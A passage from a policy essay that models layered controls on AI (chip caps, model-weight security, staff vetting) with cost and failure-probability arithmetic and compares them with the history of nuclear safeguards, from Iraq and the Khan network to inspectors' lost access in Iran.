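    - Steal one: reach the weights AND copy them out
    - Download an open-weight model that is good enough
  - Get the chips to run it

Suppose that training costs the rival $500 million, of which $400 million is for chips, that theft costs $60 million, and that the chips to run the model cost $50 million. A chip cap doubles the price of chips, and better security makes theft ten times as expensive. The prices are invented, and the table leaves out the open-weight model.

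| $ million | Train | Steal | Run | Cheapest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 500 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Chip cap | 900 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Weight security | 500 | 600 | 50 | 550 |
| Both | 900 | 600 | 100 | 700 |

Without controls, the rival steals a model. The chip cap alone adds $400 million to the cost of training, but the rival still steals, so it pays only the extra $50 million for running the model. With weight security alone, the rival trains a model instead, which raises its total cost by $440 million. Under both controls, it steals a model again, but theft costs ten times as much as it did without controls. If a good enough open-weight model exists, the rival can get it for free, so weight security adds nothing to its total cost, while the chip cap still raises that total from $50 million to $100 million.

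### Barriers that an adversary must all pass

Costs work well for modeling a rival that can buy its way through barriers, but probabilities work better for a thief who may or may not get caught. If a thief faces three barriers that each fail 10 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time.

Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause, such as a corrupt administrator with authority over all three. That cause occurs 1 percent of the time (a tenth of 10 percent) and defeats every barrier at once. Separate failures of all three coincide about another 0.07 percent of the time, for a total of about 1.1 percent, more than ten times the figure for fully independent barriers.

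| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

When several barriers fail because of a shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause or common-mode failure. The second barrier is still well worth having, but the fourth adds almost nothing, since by then nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. In an example from AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, a hurried technologist mislabels an X-ray and a hurried surgeon doesn't notice, so hurry weakens both of the hospital's checks.

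The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model is the best-known picture of layered defenses. Each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin to represent defense in depth and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later contributed the cheese image. Reason was less interested in the final mistake than in "latent conditions", such as poor maintenance or training, which managers create long before an accident. One such management decision can put holes in several slices.

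Critics have called the model simplistic and too general. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it, pointing to its continued use in high-risk industries. It has a more specific limit for export controls. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and the model as emphasizing chance over deliberate action. A smuggler or spy, however, looks for holes that line up and can wait until they do. The 0.1 percent figure, which assumes that the barriers fail independently, therefore understates the danger from anyone who can study them first.

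Perneger also asked 85 health care professionals who knew the Swiss cheese model how to make a system safer. Of these, 89 percent chose plugging a hole, but only 32 percent chose adding a slice. Both answers fit the model, but when slices share a hole, plugging it is usually the better use of resources.

### Routes of which one is enough

Each separate route gives a rival another chance to get through. Suppose a rival independently tries three routes, and the control on each holds 90 percent of the time. All three controls hold 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the rival has a 27 percent chance of getting through somewhere. Strengthening one control until it holds 99.9 percent of the time cuts that control's failures a hundredfold, but lowers the rival's overall chance only to 19 percent. Raising all three controls to 95 percent only halves each one's failures, but lowers the overall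 chance to 14 percent. Schneier compares heavy protection of a single route to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping that the enemy runs into it, instead of building a low palisade all the way around.

Averages are especially misleading when the rival can see the defenses. Suppose one regime has three controls that hold 99, 99 and 60 percent of the time, and another has three that each hold 80 percent of the time. The uneven regime has the better average, 86 percent against 80. But a rival with a single attempt will take the 60 percent route and succeed 40 percent of the time, twice as often as against the even regime. If the rival can try every route once, the uneven regime is the safer one, because the rival succeeds 41 percent of the time against it and 49 percent against the even one. Designers therefore need to know how many attempts a rival can make as well as how good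 each control is. A criminal group may get one attempt, while a large state can probably try every route.

Economists have studied the same structures as problems of cooperation. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered shared goods whose level depends on the smallest individual contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city whose safety depends on the lowest point of its wall if it has only one, or on the highest wall if it has several. Hirshleifer showed that people's tendency to contribute too little is milder in weakest-link cases and worse in best-shot cases, and the experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this. Someone who neglects the lowest stretch of a single wall reduces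 everyone's protection, including their own, but someone who neglects one of several walls can hope that a neighbor is building a higher one.

Governments that enforce the same chip control are in a weakest-link position, since a smuggler needs only one lax country. Hirshleifer's result is somewhat reassuring, but only if every government values the outcome. Varian finds that the participant with the lowest benefit relative to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is, and that reliability falls as more participants with differing costs join. A transit country that earns money from re-exporting chips and doesn't fear China's AI has little reason to match the US government's effort. Agencies that run successive barriers on one route are closer to the best-shot case, so each can assume that another will catch whatever it misses.

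*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) helps to show how controls on different routes affect each other's value. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, its O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model, production takes n tasks, and expected output is proportional to their success rates multiplied together, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. A better worker on one task adds more output when the other tasks are done well, and two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one.

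The same multiplication applies when a government tries to close every route. Improving one of three controls from 90 to 99 percent reliability raises the chance that all three hold by about 7 percentage points if the other two each hold 90 percent of the time, but by only about 2 points if they each hold half the time. On a single route, by contrast, a barrier adds less when the others are good. One that independently stops 90 percent of thieves lowers their chance of success by 90 points if it stands alone, but by only 0.9 points if two equally good barriers are already there. Closing one route well therefore strengthens the case for working on the others, while a good first barrier weakens the case for a second on the same route.

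### Can more protection make things worse?

The arithmetic so far assumes that an extra barrier does no harm. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding security forces can increase the risks they are meant to reduce.

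*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman 2004) gives examples of the three parts of Sagan's argument. First, backups often share a weakness. A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three. Second, people shirk when they know that others are checking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Third, people who feel safer take more risks, as drivers do when they wear seat belts. Export officials could make the same mistake by approving riskier chip sales because they trust a new control on model weights. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat security that hinders their work, for instance by propping open locked doors.

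Extra guards can do harm because each one might be a traitor. Suppose each guard misses an intruder 10 percent of the time and has a 0.5 percent chance of working for the intruder, and that a single traitor defeats the entire force. An attack succeeds about 10 percent of the time against one guard, 2.0 percent against two and 1.6 percent against three. A fourth guard raises the rate back to 2.0 percent, because the added risk of a traitor outweighs the reduced risk that every guard misses the intruder.

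*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) replied that the strength of these effects is an empirical question on which there were no public data. Sagan's illustration of shirking assumes that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, total effectiveness is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is each guard's effectiveness and n is the number of guards. It peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. Total effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn's versions are more believable, since many sites employ large guard forces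 and their managers evidently don't think that a sixth guard makes the whole force ineffective.

Bunn also argued that adding guards can make each one more effective. Guards will probably fight if they expect to win but may run away if they expect to lose. A larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. One traitor would be disastrous for a force of five guards facing three attackers but would make little difference to a force of twenty.

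That last reply applies poorly to model weights. Twenty loyal guards can overpower a traitor, but loyal engineers cannot recall a file that a colleague has already copied and sent abroad. Sagan's assumption that one traitor is enough is doubtful for a gunfight but realistic when one person can copy the weights without help. The two-person rule is the part of Bunn's reply that does help, because it limits what a single traitor can do.

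Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three effects into a simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. Of the three, only common-mode failure reduced security by itself. Officials' ability to supervise guards stayed fixed while the force grew, so infiltrators got in more easily. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence led officials to take on more risky facilities until the system had little margin left. Hiring more guards worked much better when supervision grew along with the force. The simulation uses assumed values, so it tests the logic of Sagan's argument, not how often such failures happen.

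Other critics thought that Sagan had gone too far. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, concluded that the value of a backup depends on how common shared causes are, how many backups already exist and what another costs. They considered general criticism of redundancy misguided and would rather people worked on the shared causes. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought the pitfalls of redundancy were overemphasized, and distinguished failures that set off other failures from failures that share an outside cause. The two kinds need different remedies. If a thief can use access to one system to open the next, the defender should isolate the systems from each other. If one budget cut weakens both the licensing office and the inspectors, isolating their computers won't help, but separate funding might.

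Bunn acknowledged that Sagan was giving a warning, not recommending against more guards. The warning is most convincing where several controls can fail from the same cause, and much less convincing as a general reason to prefer one control to several.

### A chip cap, a weight control and staff vetting

A country's AI controls might include a cap on its chips, security measures against copying model weights, and vetting of the staff who work near the weights. These controls could provide defense in depth, or they could be only as strong as the weakest one.

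| Pair | Usual relation | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Chip cap and weight control | Guards on different routes, training and theft | A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model |
| Weight control and vetting | Successive barriers, if the thief needs an insider's help | A remote intruder working alone never meets the vetting |
| Chip cap and vetting | Guards on different routes | Vetting of data center staff also helps to keep chips from being diverted |

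The chip cap and the weight control are the clearest case of controls on different routes to a model, since the cap limits training and the weight control limits theft. Each makes the other more valuable, because an actor blocked on one route can try the other. The cap is usually only a weak barrier to using a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Vetting and the weight control are not independent layers, because an insider may already have authority to pass some of the technical barriers. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. An insider is thus a shared cause of failure for the other barriers, and vetting helps mainly by making that cause rarer. In the earlier example with three barriers, adding a fourth lowered the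 chance of total failure from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. Vetting that halved the chance of the shared cause would instead lower it to about 0.6 percent.

Vetting would do much less against a rival that plans to train its own model. If a government with a chip cap adds vetting, it has two levers, but the rival would face only one of them on most routes.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

Suppose a rival can try every route, and let R be its chance of getting through a given route, found by multiplying its chances of passing each barrier on it. If the Rs are small, the rival's overall chance of success is roughly their sum. Cutting the chance of passing any one barrier by a fraction x lowers that total by about x × R. The government should therefore focus on the most open route and improve whichever barrier on it offers the largest proportional cut per dollar.

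Suppose a rival has a 40 percent chance of training a model and a 10 percent chance of stealing one. Theft requires getting past both network defenses, with a 50 percent chance of success, and insider controls, with a 20 percent chance. The rival's overall chance of obtaining a model is 46 percent. If one unit of effort can halve the chance of training a model or of passing either barrier, using it on training lowers the overall chance to 28 percent, while using it on either barrier lowers it only to 43 percent. The next unit should also go to training. Both routes then stand at 10 percent, and effort should alternate between them.

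If a rival picks the route most likely to succeed, the government has to make both training and theft harder. When each has a 10 percent chance of success, halving one achieves nothing until the government halves the other too. A budget that covers only one of the two improvements would be better spent elsewhere. Pushing both chances below the rival's chance of success with an open-weight model doesn't help either, because nobody can close that route.

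The best place for a barrier is after the routes meet, because a proportional cut there applies to all of them. In the tree for AI, that place is the supply of chips for running a model, which the rival needs whether it trained, stole or downloaded the model. This supports chip controls, but only to the extent that they restrict the use of chips for running models.

How much defense is needed also depends on how much the attacker is willing to spend. Varian models a defender and an attacker whose efforts offset each other. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If effort costs the attacker less, the defender has to sustain its maximum effort. A few strong barriers may therefore deter a criminal gang completely, but a state that badly wants a leading model can keep the defender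 spending indefinitely.

All of this requires estimates of how often each barrier fails. Bunn recommends collecting them from exercises in which mock attackers try to get into a real facility. Governments could test AI controls similarly, with trial purchases of chips and hired intruders, and would probably learn more from that than from counting their controls. But they can only test the routes they have thought of, and Schneier cautions that the person drawing an attack tree may have missed a route.

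## How nuclear safeguards are layered and how their failures were caught

Governments have run layered controls on nuclear weapons since the 1950s. A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is usually the hardest part to get. It can take the material from a civilian plant that inspectors already visit, or make it in a secret one. For decades governments guarded against the first route much better than the second, and most of the known failures involved secret plants.

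The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-linked body, runs the inspections and related checks called safeguards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member except five recognized nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors try to detect violations early enough for other governments to respond, since they cannot physically stop a government that breaks its promise. The likelihood of early detection may also deter some governments from trying.

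### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity". The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines this as roughly the amount of material a country might be able to turn into one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
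|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Estimates of how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that it has already built and tested everything else it needs. Based on these estimates, inspectors should check plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside used fuel every month, used fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium every year.

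An advisory group proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Experts still argue about them. Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) responds to an article about the weapons potential of uranium enriched to just below 20 percent, the threshold for "highly enriched" uranium. One significant quantity is 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment but about 380 kilograms at 19.75 percent, although the two materials are almost identical.

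### The layers on material

The first layer is accounting. A plant operator keeps books on its nuclear material, and inspectors check whether they balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. This works well at a reactor, where the fuel comes in large numbered pieces, but it is much harder at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error.

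Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 percent rate of false alarms, a loss must reach 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms, before they have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for 33 bombs. A monthly balance would lower the figure for a single sudden theft to about 22 kilograms. It would help less against someone who removed a little at a time, especially if the instruments erred in the same direction every month.

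Seals and cameras partly make up for this. An inspector who has measured a container can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody needs to measure the contents again. Cameras record what happens in storage areas and fuel ponds between visits. Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to establish the inventory again, which may be impossible if the operator has meanwhile moved or processed the material.

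Inspectors also visit plants, sometimes without notice, and compare the buildings with the designs the country submitted. A cheating operator might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can respond by measuring the assemblies as well as counting them, and by visiting several plants at once.

Environmental sampling checks a facility without relying on the operator's books. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The isotopes in a single particle can show the uranium's enrichment level. An operator can easily falsify a ledger, but removing every such particle from a building is very difficult. Sampling therefore doesn't usually fail for the same reasons as accounting, which makes it a largely independent layer in the sense described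 in the last section.

All of these methods once focused on places the country had declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted as a model in 1997, extended them to the search for secret plants. A country that accepts it must report on uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and must let inspectors into more places, often at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA can then judge whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

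Coverage is still uneven. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 countries had comprehensive agreements in force that year, of which 137 also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

### The layers on equipment and know-how

A country that builds a secret plant needs specialized equipment, and supplier governments try to withhold it. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members control exports of items made for nuclear use and normally require the buyer's country to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 1992, after discoveries in Iraq, they added a list of dual-use goods, such as high-strength metals and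 precision machine tools.

Interdiction targets illegal shipments already on their way. Intelligence agencies identify the cargo, and customs officers or navies stop it. Since 2003, the US-led Proliferation Security Initiative has helped governments coordinate such seizures. Interdiction is a separate barrier from licensing, but it depends on someone learning about the shipment in time.

Governments have also tried to limit the spread of know-how by giving weapons scientists other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its scientists were poorly paid or unpaid. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar center opened in Kyiv. The programs reached tens of thousands of people, but their effect is hard to measure because most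 of those who stayed in their home countries might have done so anyway. Separate personnel reliability programs vet and monitor people with access to weapons or material.

### Six failures and violations

The table shows how outsiders discovered five secret programs and one unannounced change at a declared plant. The delays are approximate and run from the start of the secret work.

| Case | What failed | Detection by safeguards | Detection by intelligence, interdiction, informants or war | Delay |
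|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections limited to declared material; export controls | None before the war | Defeat in war, then a defector's information | 9 years |
| North Korea, 1992 | Inspections started years late | Samples contradicted the plutonium declaration | Satellite images of hidden waste sites | 3 years, but months after the first inspection |
| Iran, Natanz, 2002 | Weak duty to declare new plants; export controls | Samples in 2003 exposed undeclared enrichment | Exile group named the site | 17 years |
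| Khan network and Libya, 2003 | Protection of designs; export controls | None before Libya's confession | Intelligence and a seized cargo | 16 years for the network, 6 for Libya |
| Syria, 2007 | No access to undeclared sites | Uranium particles, after the site's destruction | Intelligence, then an Israeli airstrike | 6 years |
| Iran, Fordow, 2023 | Duty to give advance notice of changes | Unannounced inspection | None needed | Probably weeks at most |

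In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the center. One of their methods used calutrons, giant electromagnets that the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Few people expected anyone to revive the method, and much of the equipment was not on export control lists. European companies and engineers also helped Iraq with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines now standard for enriching uranium.

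The outside world discovered the extent of the program only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. A defector had described the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Inspectors learned only in 1995, after another defection, that Iraq had also begun a crash program in 1990 to take highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. This was the route with the best protection, and the war interrupted the attempt before anyone outside Iraq knew of it.

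North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let a safeguards agreement take effect until 1992, when its reactor had been running for about six years. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one batch in 1990. Inspectors tested this claim with samples from the plant. Nearly 5 percent of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 each year. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so its concentration shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

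North Korea is the best case for safeguards. Inspectors caught its false declaration within months, using a method the North Koreans apparently hadn't anticipated. The United States supplied satellite images of two sites where the missing waste might be. But when the IAEA demanded access in 1993, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium program for eight years but then broke down, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Early detection had given other governments more than a decade to act, but they failed to prevent the test.

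In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly identified a secret nuclear site at Natanz, where Iran was building a large enrichment plant. Western intelligence agencies reportedly knew of it already. Building the plant in secret did not itself break the rules then in force for Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the original rule required design information only about 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material, so a country could legally spend years on construction before telling anyone.

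Iran told inspectors that it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on nuclear material. Informants had identified a workshop in Tehran, but the evidence of a violation came from samples that inspectors took there. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium even though Iran had recently renovated the building. In October 2003, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium, which it should have declared.

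**The Khan network.** Some of the particles in Iran came from used Pakistani centrifuge parts. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that supplied the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers to Pakistan, helped build its enrichment program, and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network used companies in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia and traders in Dubai. It often ordered parts separately, so a supplier or licensing officer might see only an innocent-looking component.

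American and British intelligence agencies eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port while it was carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya. Libya gave up its program that December. The seizure contributed to that decision, but Libya had already approached Britain in March, hoping to end its isolation. Libya also had trouble assembling what it had bought, and it failed to build a working enrichment plant despite ordering nearly all the parts.

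Around 2001 Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Syria had no Additional Protocol, North Korea was outside the suppliers' group, and the building's exterior hid its purpose. Israel obtained evidence of the project and bombed the reactor in September 2007. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, but they still found particles of processed uranium. In 2011, nearly four years after the bombing, the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

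Inspectors have done much better at plants they can enter. During an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023, they found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. According to the International Crisis Group, the IAEA complained that Iran had made a substantial change affecting the production of highly enriched uranium without telling it first, and increased its inspections. Iran rejected the report as incorrect. Such a change could make it quicker to build a bomb, and inspectors found it without help from a spy or a defector.

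### What inspectors have lost in Iran

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran removed surveillance equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran made. But inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

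That ended on June 13, 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. A September agreement to resume inspections lapsed within months, and the United States and Israel began attacking again on February 28, 2026. Inspectors have since had access to only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power station.

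The most dangerous material that inspectors cannot account for is uranium enriched up to 60 percent. The IAEA estimates that the stock was 440.9 kilograms when the first attacks began. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By early December 2026, inspectors had not seen it for almost 18 months. According to the glossary, turning a pure uranium compound of this kind into bomb parts would take an estimated one to three weeks if everything else were ready.

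According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the strikes probably didn't destroy the stockpile. In February 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the stockpile, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Inspectors also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. They were due to visit on the day the attacks began. The agency told member states in November that it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors don't know how many centrifuges Iran has either, so they could not rule out a small secret plant even if they found all the missing uranium.

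Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but refuses to discuss monitoring while President Trump is threatening to attack again. It also objects to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and wants the IAEA to keep inspection data confidential. Informants are a useful layer, as Natanz showed, but one layer can weaken another, because a government that suspects inspectors' reports help bombers choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out.

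Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, went to the UN Security Council in October to demand that Iran grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). On December 6 Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, arguing that neither the NPT nor any other binding agreement sets one, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

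Accounting, cameras, inspections and sampling all need the host country's consent and safe access to the building. War and Iran's response to it removed most of these layers together, an example of the common-cause failure described in the last section. Satellite images and foreign intelligence remain because they do not need Iran's permission. Unlike in Iraq in the 1980s, the IAEA can list most of what it cannot see, so other governments at least know that they have a problem.

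### Did the layers work, or did few countries want a bomb?

Safeguards were the first to expose only one of the five secret programs in the table, but that count understates their value. It leaves out any government that abandoned the idea of a secret program because it expected inspectors to catch it, and it leaves out the sampling that turned suspicions about Iran and Syria into evidence. Secret programs also took years, so even weak detection methods had many chances to catch them.

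As an invented example, suppose foreign intelligence has a 10 percent chance each year of finding a secret plant. The plant then has a 59 percent chance of staying secret for five years and a 35 percent chance of staying secret for ten. If an informant and a suspicious export order each add an independent 5 percent chance a year of exposing it, those figures fall to 35 percent and 12 percent. Layers that usually fail in any given year can therefore still catch most long projects, but they can take years to do so, which may explain why detection so often came late.

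One political scientist's alternative explanation is that most countries without the bomb never tried hard to get it. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen of them acquired the machines "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that many developing countries could now reach. Kemp found that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and countries' own engineering has kept improving.

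Today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped these earlier programs, according to MIT News's summary of the research. Kemp therefore wants institutions that reduce the motive to build nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that learned to build centrifuges do not have nuclear weapons, which fits this view. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls the research impressive but doubts that one article will settle an argument that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

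Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put more weight on skill in their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed weapons designers at American laboratories and found that the work relied heavily on judgment that was learned from colleagues and experience and never fully written down. Early weapons programs support this finding. Soviet scientists had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos, and several British scientists had worked there, but both countries still needed years to build their own bombs. If designers retired without training successors, part of the knowledge could disappear.

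Kemp and these sociologists agree that a country's own skill matters more than a stolen blueprint, but they differ on how scarce that skill is, partly because they studied different technologies. A basic centrifuge is a mechanical device that engineers can test and improve repeatedly, whereas few people have ever designed and tested a nuclear weapon. Pakistan and Libya show how much the recipient matters. Pakistan turned Khan's stolen designs into an industry with the help of many capable engineers, while Libya bought better machines decades later and made little progress.

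Politics also affects how well the layers work. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civilian nuclear power increases a country's technical ability to build weapons, but also makes a parallel weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A country that needs foreign fuel and reactors could lose them under sanctions. The historical evidence is fairly strong that layered safeguards can detect and slow secret programs, but weaker that they can stop a capable country indefinitely. After detection, the outcome depended on what the country wanted. Libya made a deal and kept it, while North Korea built nuclear weapons.

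### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison is easier to test for each layer of safeguards than as a general claim that AI is or isn't like nuclear weapons.

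| Nuclear layer | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Chip registries, with TPP as the unit | A full count doesn't show what the chips did |
| Seals and cameras | Meters built into chips | Reliable meters need years of development |
| Environmental sampling | Monitoring of power use and heat | These show a data center, not which model it trains |
| Supplier export controls | Chip licensing | Close match |
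| Interdiction | Seizure of smuggled chips | Close match |
| Work for weapons scientists | None | AI researchers already have well-paid civilian jobs |

Chips resemble nuclear material in being physical, scarce and countable, but nuclear material retains traces of how and when it was processed. Americium in North Korea's plutonium showed when the country had separated it, and enriched uranium particles exposed Iran's undeclared centrifuge tests. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterward as one used to forecast the weather. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, while plutonium from the 1980s can still be used in a bomb.

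The closest substitute for a seal or a swab is a record kept on the chip. Ansari estimates, drawing on earlier work, that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari thinks they should meet the standard of nuclear seals, which make tampering visible but not impossible. So far, the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for their training runs, without an independent technical check.

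Accounting can detect stolen plutonium because the theft reduces the plant's stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco is a closer parallel, because Urenco still had the designs afterward. But even that comparison understates the problem, since Pakistan needed years to turn the drawings into working centrifuges, while a thief with a finished model can skip the training. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore much less of an obstacle to using a stolen model than it was to building a bomb, though it still matters for anyone who wants to build the next model.

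AI has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. For plutonium, that figure has been 8 kilograms since 1977 because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about sixfold every year, and a lower estimate is threefold. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell threefold every year, 8 kilograms would become 2.7 after one year and about 0.3 after three. Inspectors could not keep adjusting their controls that quickly.

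Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that any fixed compute limit would soon go out of date. They suggest that experts regularly revise it, lowering it when a new model matches an older one with less compute. This would help with known capabilities. It would not settle what the limit is meant to prevent, because governments have not agreed on the dangers of AI as they have on the danger of a nuclear explosion. Revisions would also come too late for models already trained and published.

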